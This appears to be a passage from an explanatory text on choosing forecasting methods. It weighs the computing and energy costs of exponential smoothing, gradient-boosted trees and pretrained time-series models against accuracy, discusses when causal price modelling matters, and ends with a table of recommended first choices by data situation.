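Searching four forms instead of six cut computing time by 31 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The small lead that trees had at this level in M5 disappeared, perhaps because M5 tested a single 28-day period and gave more weight to products with higher sales. The result applies only to individual products in individual stores.

The financial savings are small. At five cents per processor-hour, Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that a billion forecasts would cost $9,850 with the trees and $5,800 with four smoothing forms. Walmart would save about $210,000 a year by forecasting weekly with the cheaper method, which is very little for a company of that size. Computing cost alone should therefore rarely decide the choice, unless a firm makes many billions of forecasts.

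Pretrained models vary a good deal in how much energy they use, depending mainly on their design. Guibert, Pasquier and colleagues (2026) measured ten of them with a power meter and with software in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on their Accuracy and Energy Consumption*. Chronos-Bolt used little energy throughout, and TimesFM had the best accuracy on Swiss weather data while also using little. Moirai-MoE used far more energy for similar errors. The study covered only pretrained models, so it doesn't show how much energy a firm would save by using exponential smoothing instead. Hyndman also lists hosting, delays and dependence on a vendor as drawbacks of pretrained models.

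The value of a more accurate forecast depends on the decision it affects. If a shop can only order a product in packs of eight, it will order one pack whether the forecast is 4 or 6. Kolassa found that a European retailer could order only 168 of 929 products singly, and 381 came in packs of twelve. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (2026), forecast errors on an electricity grid have immediate consequences. Too low a forecast means starting expensive power stations or even cutting off customers, and too high a forecast wastes fuel. A 2 percent gain in accuracy could easily be worth paying for on a grid but worth nothing in the shop.

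### When is a large model worth having anyway?

A large model can be worth having even if it forecasts no better than a small one. Exponential smoothing may predict next month's sales very well, but it can't estimate what would happen if the company raised its prices by 10 percent, because price is not in the model. Similarly, a central bank can't compare the effects of two interest rates with a model that leaves interest rates out.

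A model can forecast accurately and still give a poor estimate of what a price change would do. Suppose a shop always cuts its prices in December, when sales are high anyway. A regression on price alone would attribute the Christmas sales to the price cut. To separate the two effects, the shop has to include the time of year, even if the extra coefficients make the forecasts slightly worse. It also needs some price changes at other times of year. An experiment with prices would give better evidence. The shop can also use both models, the small one for its main forecast and the large one to estimate the effect of a price change.

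Promotions are another common case where extra information should improve the forecast. Kolassa notes that Walmart relies on them much less than most retailers do, which made M5 unusually easy for exponential smoothing. A shop planning a large promotion needs a model that includes it and staff who can explain the forecast when someone questions it.

### Sensible first choices

The table gives a starting point for common situations. The history lengths are rough guides for monthly data, and the forecaster still has to test each choice against the benchmark.

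| History | Related series | Signal in the predictors | Stability | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | Few | Weak or unknown | Fairly stable | Seasonal naive or a pretrained model |
| 4 to 20 years | Few | Weak or unknown | Fairly stable | Equal average of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta |
| 4 to 20 years | Few | Many weak predictors | Fairly stable | Ridge regression or another form of shrinkage |
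| Dozens of observations per predictor | Few | Strong | Stable | Regression with all the useful predictors |
| Short or long | Hundreds or more | Shared effects, such as prices and holidays | Fairly stable | Global model, such as gradient-boosted trees |
| Any | Few | Any | Frequent lasting shifts in level | Exponential smoothing with a high α, or a larger model corrected for its recent errors |
| Any | Any | Close to zero, as in monthly share returns | Relationships change | Historical average, or equal weights |
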